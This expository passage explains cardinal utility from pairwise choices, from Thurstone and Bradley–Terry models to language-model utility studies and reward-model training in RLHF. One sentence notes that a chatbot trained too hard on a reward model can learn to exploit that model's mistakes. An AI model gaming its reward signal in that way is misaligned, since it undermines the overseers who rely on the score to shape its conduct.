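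Peter Fishburn's theory, also from 1982, replaces the utility of an option with a number φ(x, y) for each pair. The number is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries, Fishburn averages these numbers over the possible pairs of prizes. If φ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y) for every pair, the theory reduces to expected utility. Wayne Shafer had proposed a similar function for two bundles of divisible goods in 1974. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) develops a version in which consumers' functions vary at random.

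Fishburn's theory can be used to recommend a choice even when preferences form a cycle. Suppose, as before, that φ(A, B) = 2, φ(B, C) = 1 and φ(C, A) = 1. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of A, a 1/4 chance of B and a 1/2 chance of C ties with each of the three options. Against A, for example, the average φ is 1/4 × 0 − 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0. The person prefers no option on the list to this lottery, but for each option there is another they prefer. Every finite list has at least one lottery to which the person prefers no option on the list.

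The theory requires much more information than a utility function does. For the eight bundles, φ has 28 values, one for each pair, and comparisons of sure bundles reveal only which of these are positive. A researcher who can offer lotteries can also measure the relative sizes of these values, as she can with expected utility. But if the person's preferences are cyclic, even perfect measurements of all 28 will not give her a single number for the value of the guitar.

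## Inferring the size of a preference from how often it is chosen

A person who always gives the same answers reveals only the order of the options. If the answers vary, a researcher can also count how often each option wins. Suppose someone chooses the laptop over the bicycle 73 per cent of the time and the laptop over the guitar 88 per cent of the time. The person's preference for the laptop then seems to be stronger over the guitar than over the bicycle. Mosteller and Nogee used frequencies like these only to find ties, although Thurstone had already used them to measure how far apart the options are.

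### Thurstone's model

Thurstone explained his method with samples of handwriting. Someone who judges the same sample many times won't find it equally good each time. He assumed that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The mean is the sample's scale value, and the standard deviation is its dispersion, which is larger for an ambiguous sample. When people compare two samples, they name whichever seems better at that moment.

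The same idea works for utility. Let u(A) be the average utility of option A and σ(A) its dispersion. On each occasion the person names A over B if A's utility at that moment is higher. The difference between two such normal quantities is itself normal. Its average is u(A) − u(B), and its standard deviation is

s = √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The probability of naming A is therefore

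P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this relation in reverse, to work out the gap between two scale values from the percentage of judgements. If s is the same for every pair, it can serve as the unit. A 50–50 split then means a gap of 0, 73–27 a gap of about 0.6, and 84–16 a gap of about 1.

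### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, which companies now use to train reward models. We can derive it by replacing Thurstone's normal noise with independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on its upper side. The chance that B's utility at a given moment is below x is then exp(−e^(u(B) − x)). To find the probability that A wins, we multiply this chance by the density of A's utility at x and integrate over all x. Substituting t = e^(−x) gives

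∫ e^u(A) exp(−t(e^u(A) + e^u(B))) dt, for t from 0 to infinity,

which equals e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)). Dividing top and bottom by e^u(A) gives the usual form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

The gap in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 9 to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model fits if and only if we can assign each option a positive number such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. They also note that adding a constant to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the utility scale.

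Additivity fixes the zero of the utility scale, so in the running example a few percentages can determine the ratios between utilities, which 28 consistent answers could not. Suppose the person chooses b over g, l over b, and gb over l 73 per cent of the time each. If equal percentages mean equal gaps in utility, then b − g, l − b and g + b − l all equal the same number d, so g = 2d, b = 3d and l = 4d. The guitar is therefore worth half as much as the laptop under both Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model.

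In 1952 Thurstone described an experiment in progress that used the same method. He was asking several hundred people to choose between single birthday presents, and between a pair of presents and a third. He expected additivity to hold well enough for a few different objects.

### Debreu's condition

Both models assume a particular shape for the noise. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Debreu showed that a rich enough set of options makes that unnecessary. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out his result. Write P(A, B) for the probability that a person who must choose names A over B. They want a utility function for which P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). Debreu proved that one exists under three conditions:

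- Whenever P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D), it is also true that P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).
- If one option beats A with a probability below q and another does so with a probability above q, some option beats A with probability exactly q.
- P(A, C) depends continuously on P(A, B) and P(B, C).

Davidson and Marschak call the first of these the quadruple condition. It must hold if such a utility function exists, because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) is equivalent to u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D).

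Under these conditions the utility function is cardinal. The researcher can look for an option C that loses to A exactly as often as it beats B, which places C halfway between A and B in utility. She can then divide each half in the same way, and so on. She doesn't have to specify how large a utility gap a 73 per cent split represents.

The eight bundles don't meet the second condition, because usually no bundle would win exactly as often as the researcher needs. The researcher can then infer only inequalities from the percentages. Suppose the laptop beats the guitar 90 per cent of the time and beats the bicycle 80 per cent of the time, and the bicycle beats the guitar 70 per cent of the time. If the guitar has a utility of 0 and the laptop a utility of 1, the bicycle's utility could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. To narrow this range, the researcher has to assume a link function, the curve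 that turns a difference in utility into a probability.

### How much the link function contributes

For the three items, her choice between the usual links matters little, because Thurstone's normal link and the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model both put the bicycle at about 0.38. Their estimates differ much more for lopsided pairs. The table shows the gap inferred from each split under each link, with the gap for a 75–25 split as the unit. The last column uses the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme swings are much more frequent.

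| Split | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 75–25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90–10 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 3.08 |
| 99–1 | 4.18 | 3.45 | 31.82 |
| 99.9–0.1 | 6.29 | 4.58 | 318.31 |

If one pair splits 75 to 25 and another splits 99 to 1, the second utility gap is 4.2 times the first under a logistic link, about 3.4 times under a normal link, and about 32 times under a Cauchy link. I see nothing in the choices themselves that rules out something like the Cauchy figure.

 

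In principle, a researcher can use the data to distinguish the links. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 90.0 per cent of the time under the logistic link and 91.1 per cent under the normal one. But even a researcher who knew the first two percentages exactly would need more than 2,500 answers about A and C to distinguish these predictions with reasonable confidence.

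Coarse options make this worse. The links agree when two options nearly tie, but a researcher can't adjust coarse options to bring them close to a tie, so many pairs will be lopsided. In the running example, with the three 73 per cent splits, the person should name the guitar over the bicycle and laptop together about once in 150 answers under the logistic link, but less than once in 900 under the normal link.

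Lopsided pairs also give the least reliable estimates of the gap. If the weaker option wins 2 times in 100 instead of 1, the logistic estimate falls from 4.60 to 3.89. If it wins 26 times in 100 instead of 25, the estimate falls only from 1.10 to 1.05. Changing one answer moves the estimate about 13 times as much in the lopsided pair.

### When one option always wins

Researchers normally choose the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If one option beats another all 20 times, a larger gap between their utilities always makes that result more probable, so there is no finite estimate.

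With more than two options, utility estimates can be finite even if one option always beats another, because losses in other pairs can limit the estimated gap between the two. The results can be represented as a graph with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. Finite estimates exist, and are unique up to a constant, exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

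To see why, divide the options into any two groups. If one group won every comparison between them, raising all its utilities by the same amount always makes the data more probable, so no finite estimates fit best. If no option in one group was compared with an option in the other, raising one group's utilities by the same amount doesn't change the probability of the data, so the estimates aren't unique. Strong connectivity rules out both cases because it requires each group to have beaten the other at least once. Too large a gap between the groups would then make some observed answer nearly impossible, which keeps the estimates finite. For the logistic and normal links, the logarithm of the probability of the data is also strictly concave in the utility gaps, so it has only one peak.

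The eight bundles fail this test if every item is worth having. The full bundle, gbl, contains all the others, so it never loses, and the empty bundle never wins, however many questions the person answers. The other six bundles get finite values only if the person sometimes chooses a single item over a pair, such as l over gb.

A common fix is to add half a win to each side. A result of 20 wins to none then gives odds of 41 to 1 and a logistic gap of 3.7. But 200 wins to none gives a gap of 6.0, so the estimate for an option that never loses depends on how many times the researcher asked.

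### Far apart or easy to compare?

With g = 2 on the logistic scale, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose the bicycle alone over the guitar and bicycle 12 per cent of the time. Almost nobody would, since the larger bundle is the same bicycle plus a guitar. The person wavers between the laptop and the bicycle partly because the two are hard to compare. The model can't account for this because it converts every choice percentage into a difference in utility.

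Davidson and Marschak pointed out that a person will always take 6 cents over 5, and will also always take thousands of dollars over nothing. If equal choice probabilities mean equal differences in utility, the extra cent is worth as much as the thousands of dollars. They cited an old maxim from the study of perception, that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". They suggested leaving out pairs in which the same option is always chosen, but hadn't worked out how this would affect the theory.

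Leaving them out doesn't remove the problem. Someone undecided between a bicycle and a laptop may choose each about half the time, even when the laptop comes with £20, yet always choose the laptop with £20 over the laptop alone. Davidson and Marschak show that their kind of utility function requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The laptop with £20 should therefore always beat the bicycle, but it wins only about half the time. The condition also fails if the person chooses the laptop with £20 over the laptop alone 95 per cent of the time. Tversky and Edward Russo found a related effect in 1969, when people judged the sizes of geometric figures more reliably if the figures had similar shapes.

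Thurstone knew that equal percentages needn't mean equal distances. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), he imagined three handwriting samples, A, B and C, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. B beats A and C beats B, each 71 per cent of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

The wording of the question can also affect how often each option is chosen. Thurstone describes a master's thesis by the anthropologist Fred Eggan, who asked five groups to choose between nationalities. One group said which they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages differed considerably, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone thought the wording probably affected the dispersions a lot and the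 order only a little. If so, changing the wording changes the distances between options much more than their order.

One reply is to estimate the dispersions instead of assuming they are equal. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a way to do this and a criterion for deciding when it is worthwhile. The method needs a fairly long list of options. Once the researcher has fixed the zero and unit, three options have four unknowns but supply only three percentages, while five options have eight unknowns and supply ten percentages. Even with a long list, the dispersions can't represent how similar two options are, because each dispersion describes a single option. Thurstone's correlation r can represent similarity, but if every pair has its own r, there are more unknowns than percentages however long the list is.

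A researcher can at least check whether the gaps add up. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 75 per cent of the time. From the first two percentages, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 90 per cent of the time, so the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fitted model is the closest approximation to the true percentages, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The estimates therefore depend partly on which questions the researcher asks. The estimated gap between A and C is 1.5 if she asks about all three pairs equally often, and 2.2 if she leaves out A against C.

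People often answer faster when their preference is stronger, so response times could help rank pairs by strength of preference even when the choice in each pair is unanimous. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use this in *ResponseRank* to estimate utilities, but warn that response times also depend on the person's speed and the task's complexity. They therefore rank comparisons by speed only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. They note that a ranking of comparisons by strength can, under reasonable assumptions, identify utility up to the choice of zero and unit. In tests on artificial data, their method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

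Those tests used simulated response times from models that link speed to the difference in utility. Real people would probably choose the laptop with £20 over the laptop alone instantly, although the difference is only £20, so speed seems to have the same weakness as frequency.

Lotteries provide a better check, because they measure utility differently. Davidson and Marschak required a utility function both to match the choice probabilities and to give an even chance of two prizes the average of their utilities. If choice frequencies put a guitar halfway between two other prizes and lotteries put it somewhere else, at least one method isn't measuring how much the person values it. A researcher who only wants to predict how often people will choose the guitar can ignore the discrepancy.

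### Language models' choices between large outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. The options were 500 short, extremely coarse descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B".

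In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that they posed 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs 20 times each, with each outcome listed first in half the trials. They mostly chose pairs whose estimated utilities were close, which reduces the problem of lopsided data. They used the answers to estimate an average utility and a dispersion for every outcome, and tested the estimates on pairs they had held back.

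| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more frequent choice | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-back pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |

The figure for random choice in the top row is above 50 per cent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues also report that cycles fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models.

Testing on new pairs was a sensible precaution. William Revelle, who wrote a widely available program for Thurstone's method, warns that 100 random rankings can give a practically perfect fit by the program's own measure. In random data every split is close to 50–50, and a scale with nearly equal values reproduces those splits easily but can't predict which option will win in a new pair.

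Still, the 92 per cent is evidence only about the order of the utilities, because Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the more frequent choice. Any other utilities in the same order would have scored the same. Twenty answers also provide little information about the size of large gaps. Under the normal link, the better outcome wins 97.7 per cent of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.9 per cent when it is 3, so all 20 answers will usually agree in both cases.

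Their test with lotteries bears more directly on size. They estimated the utility of gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The discrepancy was smaller for models that did better on a test of general knowledge. This is some evidence that the larger models' utilities reflect the size of preferences as well as their order, although the discrepancy could still be large for those models.

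The fitted model also assumes that the fluctuations of any two outcomes are independent. It allows some outcomes to be more ambiguous than others, but it doesn't allow similar outcomes to be easier to compare. The list included several sums of money, and a language model could easily choose $500,000 over $10 every time but choose inconsistently between either sum and something quite different.

Another difficulty is interpreting a 50–50 split. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same outcome in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns a repeated "A" or "B" into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They found that the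 utilities predicted held-back choices better with this averaging.

That pattern fits indecision and indifference equally well. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, indecision would be the better description, and an even split would be a poor reason to give the car and the money the same utility.

The most widely noticed results were exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these by assuming that the utility of N lives is a ln N + b, with different values of a and b for each country, and finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' utilities were equal. Because an exchange rate is based on equal utilities, it depends less on the link function than a claim about the size of a gap in utility would. But like Thurstone's curves for hats and shoes, it relies on the logarithm for any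 quantities that weren't in the questions.

The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across translations of the questions into other languages, rewordings, and changes to the option labels. A correlation doesn't change if every gap between utilities shrinks in proportion, so it wouldn't reveal a rewording that made all the answers less decisive.

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that the question describes each outcome as an observation about the world and leaves the model to assume what the world was like before. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure, however much it values the cure itself.

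## What a reward model recovers from pairwise labels

Companies that build chatbots want people's judgements on far more answers than people can read. They therefore train a reward model, a network that learns from a limited number of comparisons to give any answer a score. Training usually goes as follows:

1. A language model receives a request, called the prompt, and writes two complete answers.
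2. An annotator, a person paid to compare answers, reads both and names the better one.
3. The reward model reads the prompt with each answer and gives each answer a score.
4. The training program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's to get the margin m. It then computes the loss, −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice.
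5. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to more pairs.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a recent version of the last three steps. Suppose the network scores two answers 1.2 and 0.7. If the annotator picks the first, the margin is 0.5, the model's probability for that choice is 62 per cent, and the loss is 0.47. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is 0.97 and the program changes the scores more.

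Some companies ask annotators to rank several answers instead. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), OpenAI treated every pair in such a ranking as a comparison when training InstructGPT. Four ranked answers give six pairs, which cannot contain a cycle because the annotator had to put the answers in order.

The answers are coarse options. The annotator has to choose one whole answer, and can't combine the facts in the first with the tone of the second. Someone could create a close variant of either answer by editing a sentence, but annotators normally see only the two originals.

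### How a network replaces the missing comparisons

These data are much sparser than the 28 comparisons of the eight bundles. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, which had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

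If every answer had its own free score, the comparisons would form thousands of unconnected pairs, each with a winner that had never lost, so no finite scores would fit best. A reward model avoids this because the same network scores every answer. It turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list. Answers with similar embeddings get similar scores, so a comparison of two answers about mending a puncture also affects the scores of other answers about bicycles. Additivity linked the bundles' scores in a similar way, because three values determined all eight.

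Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons across the range of embeddings, the differences between estimated scores approach the true differences. They assume that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training finds nearly the best possible network.

Their theorem resembles the recovery theorem of Chambers and colleagues, in which continuity let Alice learn about an option from others close to it. But Alice used options that were close in Bob's preferences, whereas a reward model generalizes from answers that are close in its embedding. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may have almost the same embedding, even though one is dangerous. If so, comparisons of similar answers will lead the reward model to score this pair incorrectly.

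### A free constant for every prompt

Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to that prompt doesn't change the loss, and this number can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and calls such a model "not an absolute measurement device".

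For example, suppose two answers to a cooking question score 1 and 3, and two answers to a tax question score 2 and 5. Someone who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four keeps one from each question. If both cooking scores rise by 10, the comparisons within each question stay the same, but the same rule now keeps both cooking answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much these constants matter when companies use scores to select training data from many prompts. They took 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and kept the 30 per cent of answers that a reward model scored highest. With six reward models, the average rating of the selected answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same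 prompt. This kept the order within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The original constants therefore contained useful information, even though three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, which don't determine the constants. Those three lost at least about as much as any of the models trained on ratings. Their constants were probably informative because the network applies what it learns about good answers to every prompt, but the comparisons don't guarantee this.

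Adding information about the constants helped further. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some networks to match both the average rating of each prompt's answers and the differences between them, and others to match only the differences. At the larger of two sizes, the networks trained on both selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, although they ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3 against 76.1 per cent). A company that compared the networks by pairwise accuracy, the usual test, would therefore have chosen the ones that selected lower-rated answers.

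Comparing answers to different prompts could also fix the constants. Sun and colleagues favour this approach and prove that, under certain assumptions, annotators would make fewer mistakes, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt. It is less clear what an annotator would mean by preferring, for example, a good recipe to a mediocre explanation of income tax.

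### Uses that need only the order and uses that need sizes

People often use a reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several generated answers to a prompt. This requires only that the scores put the answers in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore doesn't have to predict choice percentages accurately. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without using the other answer as input.

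Reinforcement learning is more demanding. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, because a chatbot that pursues the score too hard can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize the average of

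r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of three answers, and β is 1. The table shows the results for two sets of scores that rank the answers in the same order.

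| Answer | First score | Final probability | Second score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 4 | 93.6% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 4.7% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 1.7% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of the three answers gives A under both sets of scores, but reinforcement learning produces two quite different chatbots. The second chatbot has almost stopped writing B, even though B and C have the same scores in both columns.

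Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing, because Z(x) would grow by the same factor, so the free constants don't matter here. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which the company chooses anyway. The relative size of the differences does matter, both within a prompt and between prompts, because one β applies to all of them. Reinforcement learning with a penalty therefore needs cardinal utility, though the zero can differ between prompts.

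Without the penalty, the best model would always write the highest-scoring answer, so only the top of the order would matter. Some newer methods keep the penalty but skip the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the chatbot directly, using β times the log of π/π₀ as the score. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it needs the same information about the sizes of score differences.

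Forced choices don't record how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, with ordinary training, the estimated strength depends on how the network generalizes between comparisons. Because the usual accuracy test checks only the order of the options, they propose measuring the correlation between true and estimated distances in utility instead, but the true distances are generally unknown outside artificial data.

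### When no score fits

So far we have assumed that the annotators' choices fit some set of Bradley–Terry scores. Pukdee and colleagues describe one way to guarantee this. Suppose a company draws every preferred answer from one source and, independently, every rejected answer to the same prompt from another. Bradley–Terry scores then exist, and an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability of producing it to the second's. An answer that the first source produces four times as often as the second scores log 4, or about 1.4.

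The quality of this score depends on the sources. If the first source is a better language model that also uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score whether or not they help anyone. The guarantee also fails if the company makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent.

If no Bradley–Terry score exists, training still finds the closest approximation to the true percentages, which Pukdee and colleagues call a projection. Let p be the true share of choices for one answer in a pair, and q the share that the model predicts. With unlimited data, training minimizes the average of

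p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart.

More data brings the estimates closer to the projection, which can differ from the true percentages. In an artificial test, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of percentages so that no score fitted them but the projection stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted percentages fell from 10.2 points to 6.6 with the altered percentages, and from 6.9 to 2.8 with the original ones.

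How often annotators compare each pair can decide which answer scores highest. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores must reproduce each answer's total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 70 + 40 = 110 times, B wins 30 + 70 = 100 times, and C wins 30 + 60 = 90 times, so the scores rank them A, B, C. If annotators never compare one of the pairs, the scores always fit the win rates of the other two exactly. The table sets the lowest score in each row to 0.

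| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 | A, B, C |
| All but B–C | 0.85 | 0 | 1.25 | C, A, B |
| All but A–B | 0 | 1.25 | 0.41 | B, C, A |
| All but A–C | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0 | A, B, C |

Without the B–C comparisons, the model predicts that C beats B 78 per cent of the time, but B actually wins 70 per cent of those comparisons. The researcher could not detect this error from her data, because the model matches both percentages she has.

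The ranking can change even if annotators compare every pair. B overtakes A if they compare A with B less than three quarters as often as each of the other pairs. C overtakes A if they compare B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. If a Bradley–Terry score had existed, these frequencies wouldn't have mattered, as long as the comparisons linked all three answers.

In practice, the language model that writes the answers largely determines which kinds of answer labelers compare. Suppose each answer is brief, detailed or cautious in style. If a new version of the language model writes fewer cautious answers, the reward model could rank a different style first, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

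### Margin and connectivity

When a score does exist, Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties determine how easily a network learns the order. One is the margin between the true scores of two answers. If the margin is larger than the error in the estimated difference, the network orders the two answers correctly. In artificial data, they widened the smallest margins by spreading the true scores more evenly without changing their order. Networks then learned the order from fewer comparisons.

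Pairs in which one answer is much better than the other help a reward model learn the order of answers, but they give unreliable estimates of the size of the gap. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality. A company that only wants to pick the best answer can still use pairs with large gaps, though they would work badly for reinforcement learning.

The other property is connectivity, which measures whether the comparisons can expose the network's mistakes. Suppose the network could learn two scoring functions that differ on the answers the company will use the model on, but match on every pair that annotators compared. The data then can't distinguish the two functions, and connectivity is zero. For a plain list of options, connectivity depends on how well the comparisons link the options.

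Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, using another reward model's judgements as the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
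| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. Those two datasets concentrate on safety, so their comparisons cover fewer of the differences that matter for general requests. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF even though it had the lowest connectivity. Four datasets are little evidence, and the best result came from the dataset that also supplied the test.

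### Attention and habit

An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, but it may also mean that annotators missed a serious difference between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds that an annotator chooses one answer over another as

d + a × (difference in reward).

The reward is the value the annotator would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The attention a is high when the difference between the two answers is easy to notice and zero when annotators miss it completely. The default d stands for habits unrelated to the reward, such as choosing the first answer or the one in a familiar format. Both a and d can vary from pair to pair.

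Xing gives a test for whether any Bradley–Terry score fits. For each cycle of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, the test adds up the log odds that the first answer in each pair wins. A score exists if and only if the sum is zero for every cycle. If a score exists, each answer's score enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the terms cancel. Conversely, if every sum is zero, we can give one answer a score of 0 and every other answer the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons leading from it to the first. Any two chains give the same score, because going out along one and back along the other makes a cycle, whose sum is zero. In the earlier example the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.41 = 2.1, so no score fits.

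A reward model can rank options wrongly even if the majority choices are transitive. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and annotators have no habits that affect their choices. Their attention is low when they compare A with B or C, but high when they compare B with C. With suitable numbers, A beats B and C about 60 per cent of the time each, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. Every majority is right, but the reward model puts B first because B gains more from its large margin over C than it loses by being worse than A. In 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times and A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times.

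Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The cyclic part of the log odds, which no score can represent, made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and would reach 4.2 per cent less than once in a hundred times. A single score per language model therefore fits closely but not exactly. The excess shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and was no longer significant once pairs with few votes were included. Xing acknowledges that mixing votes from different people and prompts can produce cycles even when every voter is paying attention.

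Even if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, that doesn't show that the scores measure what people value. Suppose annotators give every pair equal attention, but each answer's format gives it a fixed advantage. The log odds still add up to zero, and the reward model includes the advantage in the score. A worse answer can then score higher because of its format, and no one could detect this from the data.

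If annotators choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, the log odds are about 0.4. Attention and habits can also explain that percentage in many ways.

| Difference in reward (A minus B) | Attention | Default in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Xing proves that any rewards can fit any set of percentages strictly between 0 and 100 if each pair can have its own default. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair fit, because attention can make up for the size of each difference in reward. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, since they only measure the log odds more precisely.

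The proof is less damaging than it sounds because it allows attention and the default choice to differ for every pair. This leaves more unknowns than percentages to estimate them from, as in Thurstone's model when each pair has its own correlation. Researchers can remove some of this freedom, for example by showing each pair in both orders, which cancels out a habit of choosing the first answer but not a habit of choosing the longer one.

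The time a person takes to choose can carry more information about the size of a difference than the choice itself. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still very little but about 350 times as much as the choice carried.

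## Labels from undecided and disagreeing annotators

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and how often depends on what they are judging. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, two people agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of responses from conversations about dementia care. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' κ, a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

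Agreement is higher when annotators have clear criteria. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol and gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons, with a κ of 0.71. They often used the tie labels, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator was confused.

These figures don't show whether each person would make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. The rate was 74 per cent (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons,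 that difference could easily be chance, but even strong preferences reversed or disappeared about a quarter of the time.

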